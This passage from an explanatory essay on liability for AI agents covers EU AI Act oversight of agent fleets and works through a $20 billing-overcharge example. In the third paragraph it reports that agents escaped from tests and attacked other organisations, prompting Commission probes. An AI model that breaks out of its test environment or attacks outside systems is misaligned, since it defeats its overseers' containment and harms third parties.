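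The Act's oversight rule fits large fleets of agents less well. It requires designs that let people intervene in or stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't limit how many agents one person may oversee, so a company could name one reviewer for 10,000 agents. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It says a company should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what triggers their intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A company with a large fleet should also have to show how many cases each reviewer handles and how many planted errors they catch.

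Gardhouse and colleagues see a more basic problem in the Act, which assumes that a system has clear boundaries and stable risks, and that responsibility can be divided neatly between companies. An agent that finds new tools or starts other agents may not fit any of these assumptions. They also doubt that requiring providers to disclose information is enough when responsibility is spread among many parties.

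A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over agents that escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

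The Act exempts research, so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. If the exemption applies, the Act would not cover the kind of run that did the most visible damage in 2026, and victims would have to rely on ordinary liability and hacking laws.

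### 10,000 people who each lost $20

In the billing case, suppose that 1 per cent of the customers notice the overcharge and complain. The company refunds those 100 people a total of $2,000. It may close each complaint separately without discovering that they all have the same cause, and the other 9,900 customers lose $198,000.

Refunds also give the company little reason to prevent the fault. If better testing costs $50,000 and would save customers $200,000, it is worth doing. But a company that expects to refund only $2,000 would save money by skipping the tests.

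The table compares the alternatives. It assumes that legal fees and administration take 30 per cent of a collective claim, and that a court treats every overcharge as a separate violation under California's $2,500 penalty.

| Response | The company pays | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds to those who complain | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Collective claim | $200,000 | $140,000, or $14 each |
| Penalty | Up to $25 million | Nothing, unless the court also orders repayment |
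| Report of the total to a regulator | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

A collective claim makes the company pay for all the harm. Judge Richard Posner explained in 2004 why such claims exist: "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." These claims are easier to prove when the agents are identical copies, because one fault may explain every overcharge. If an expert checks 300 overcharges at random and finds the same fault in all of them, then by the rule of three, probably at most about 1 per cent of the rest have another cause.

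Companies can sometimes block collective claims by contract. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that federal law allowed AT&T to enforce a contract that made customers bring their claims one at a time in private arbitration. The customers had objected to a $30.22 tax charge on a phone advertised as free. A billing company with a similar contract might never face a collective claim in the US.

A regulator's penalty doesn't depend on customers joining together, and it can deter even when detection is unlikely. By the calculation used earlier for bus fares, a company that gains $20 from an overcharge and risks a $2,500 penalty breaks even if regulators catch 0.8 per cent of overcharges. But penalties totalling $25 million would be 125 times the harm, which is excessive for an honest mistake the company quickly corrected. That total would make more sense if the company had known about the fault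 and kept billing. Penalties that large could also discourage companies from looking for faults, unless those that report their own faults pay less.

Reporting the total harm comes first in practice, because nobody can bring a collective claim or impose a penalty for harm they don't know about. The reporting threshold has to apply to the combined harm from one cause. A rule covering only losses above $10,000 per customer would never apply to a $20 overcharge, while one covering losses above $100,000 per fault would apply after 5,000 such overcharges. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents seems closer to the per-customer rule. Agent Liability EU, a compliance site, lists death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property among the incidents the duty covers, none of which describes a $20 overcharge.

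The company also can't report overcharges it hasn't found. Its 100 complaints add up to only $2,000, far below the $100,000 threshold, so it should also check a random sample of bills. If the 10,000 overcharges are among a million bills, checking 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Even a complete report does not explain to an individual customer why their bill was wrong. For some customers the harm is much larger than $20, for example if the charge overdraws their bank account and the bank adds fees. These customers need someone to look at their case. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions involving high-risk systems, but only if the decision affects them significantly, which rules out most $20 overcharges.

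Having staff write 10,000 explanations at $30 each would cost $300,000, more than the customers lost. The company can instead investigate the shared fault once and add the details of each bill from its logs. A customer might learn that the agent read the 3 April on their invoice as 4 March and wrongly charged a late fee. The explanation should come from the records and from tests of the fault, because an instance's written reasoning may not show what led to its decision, and a new instance would be explaining a charge it did not make.
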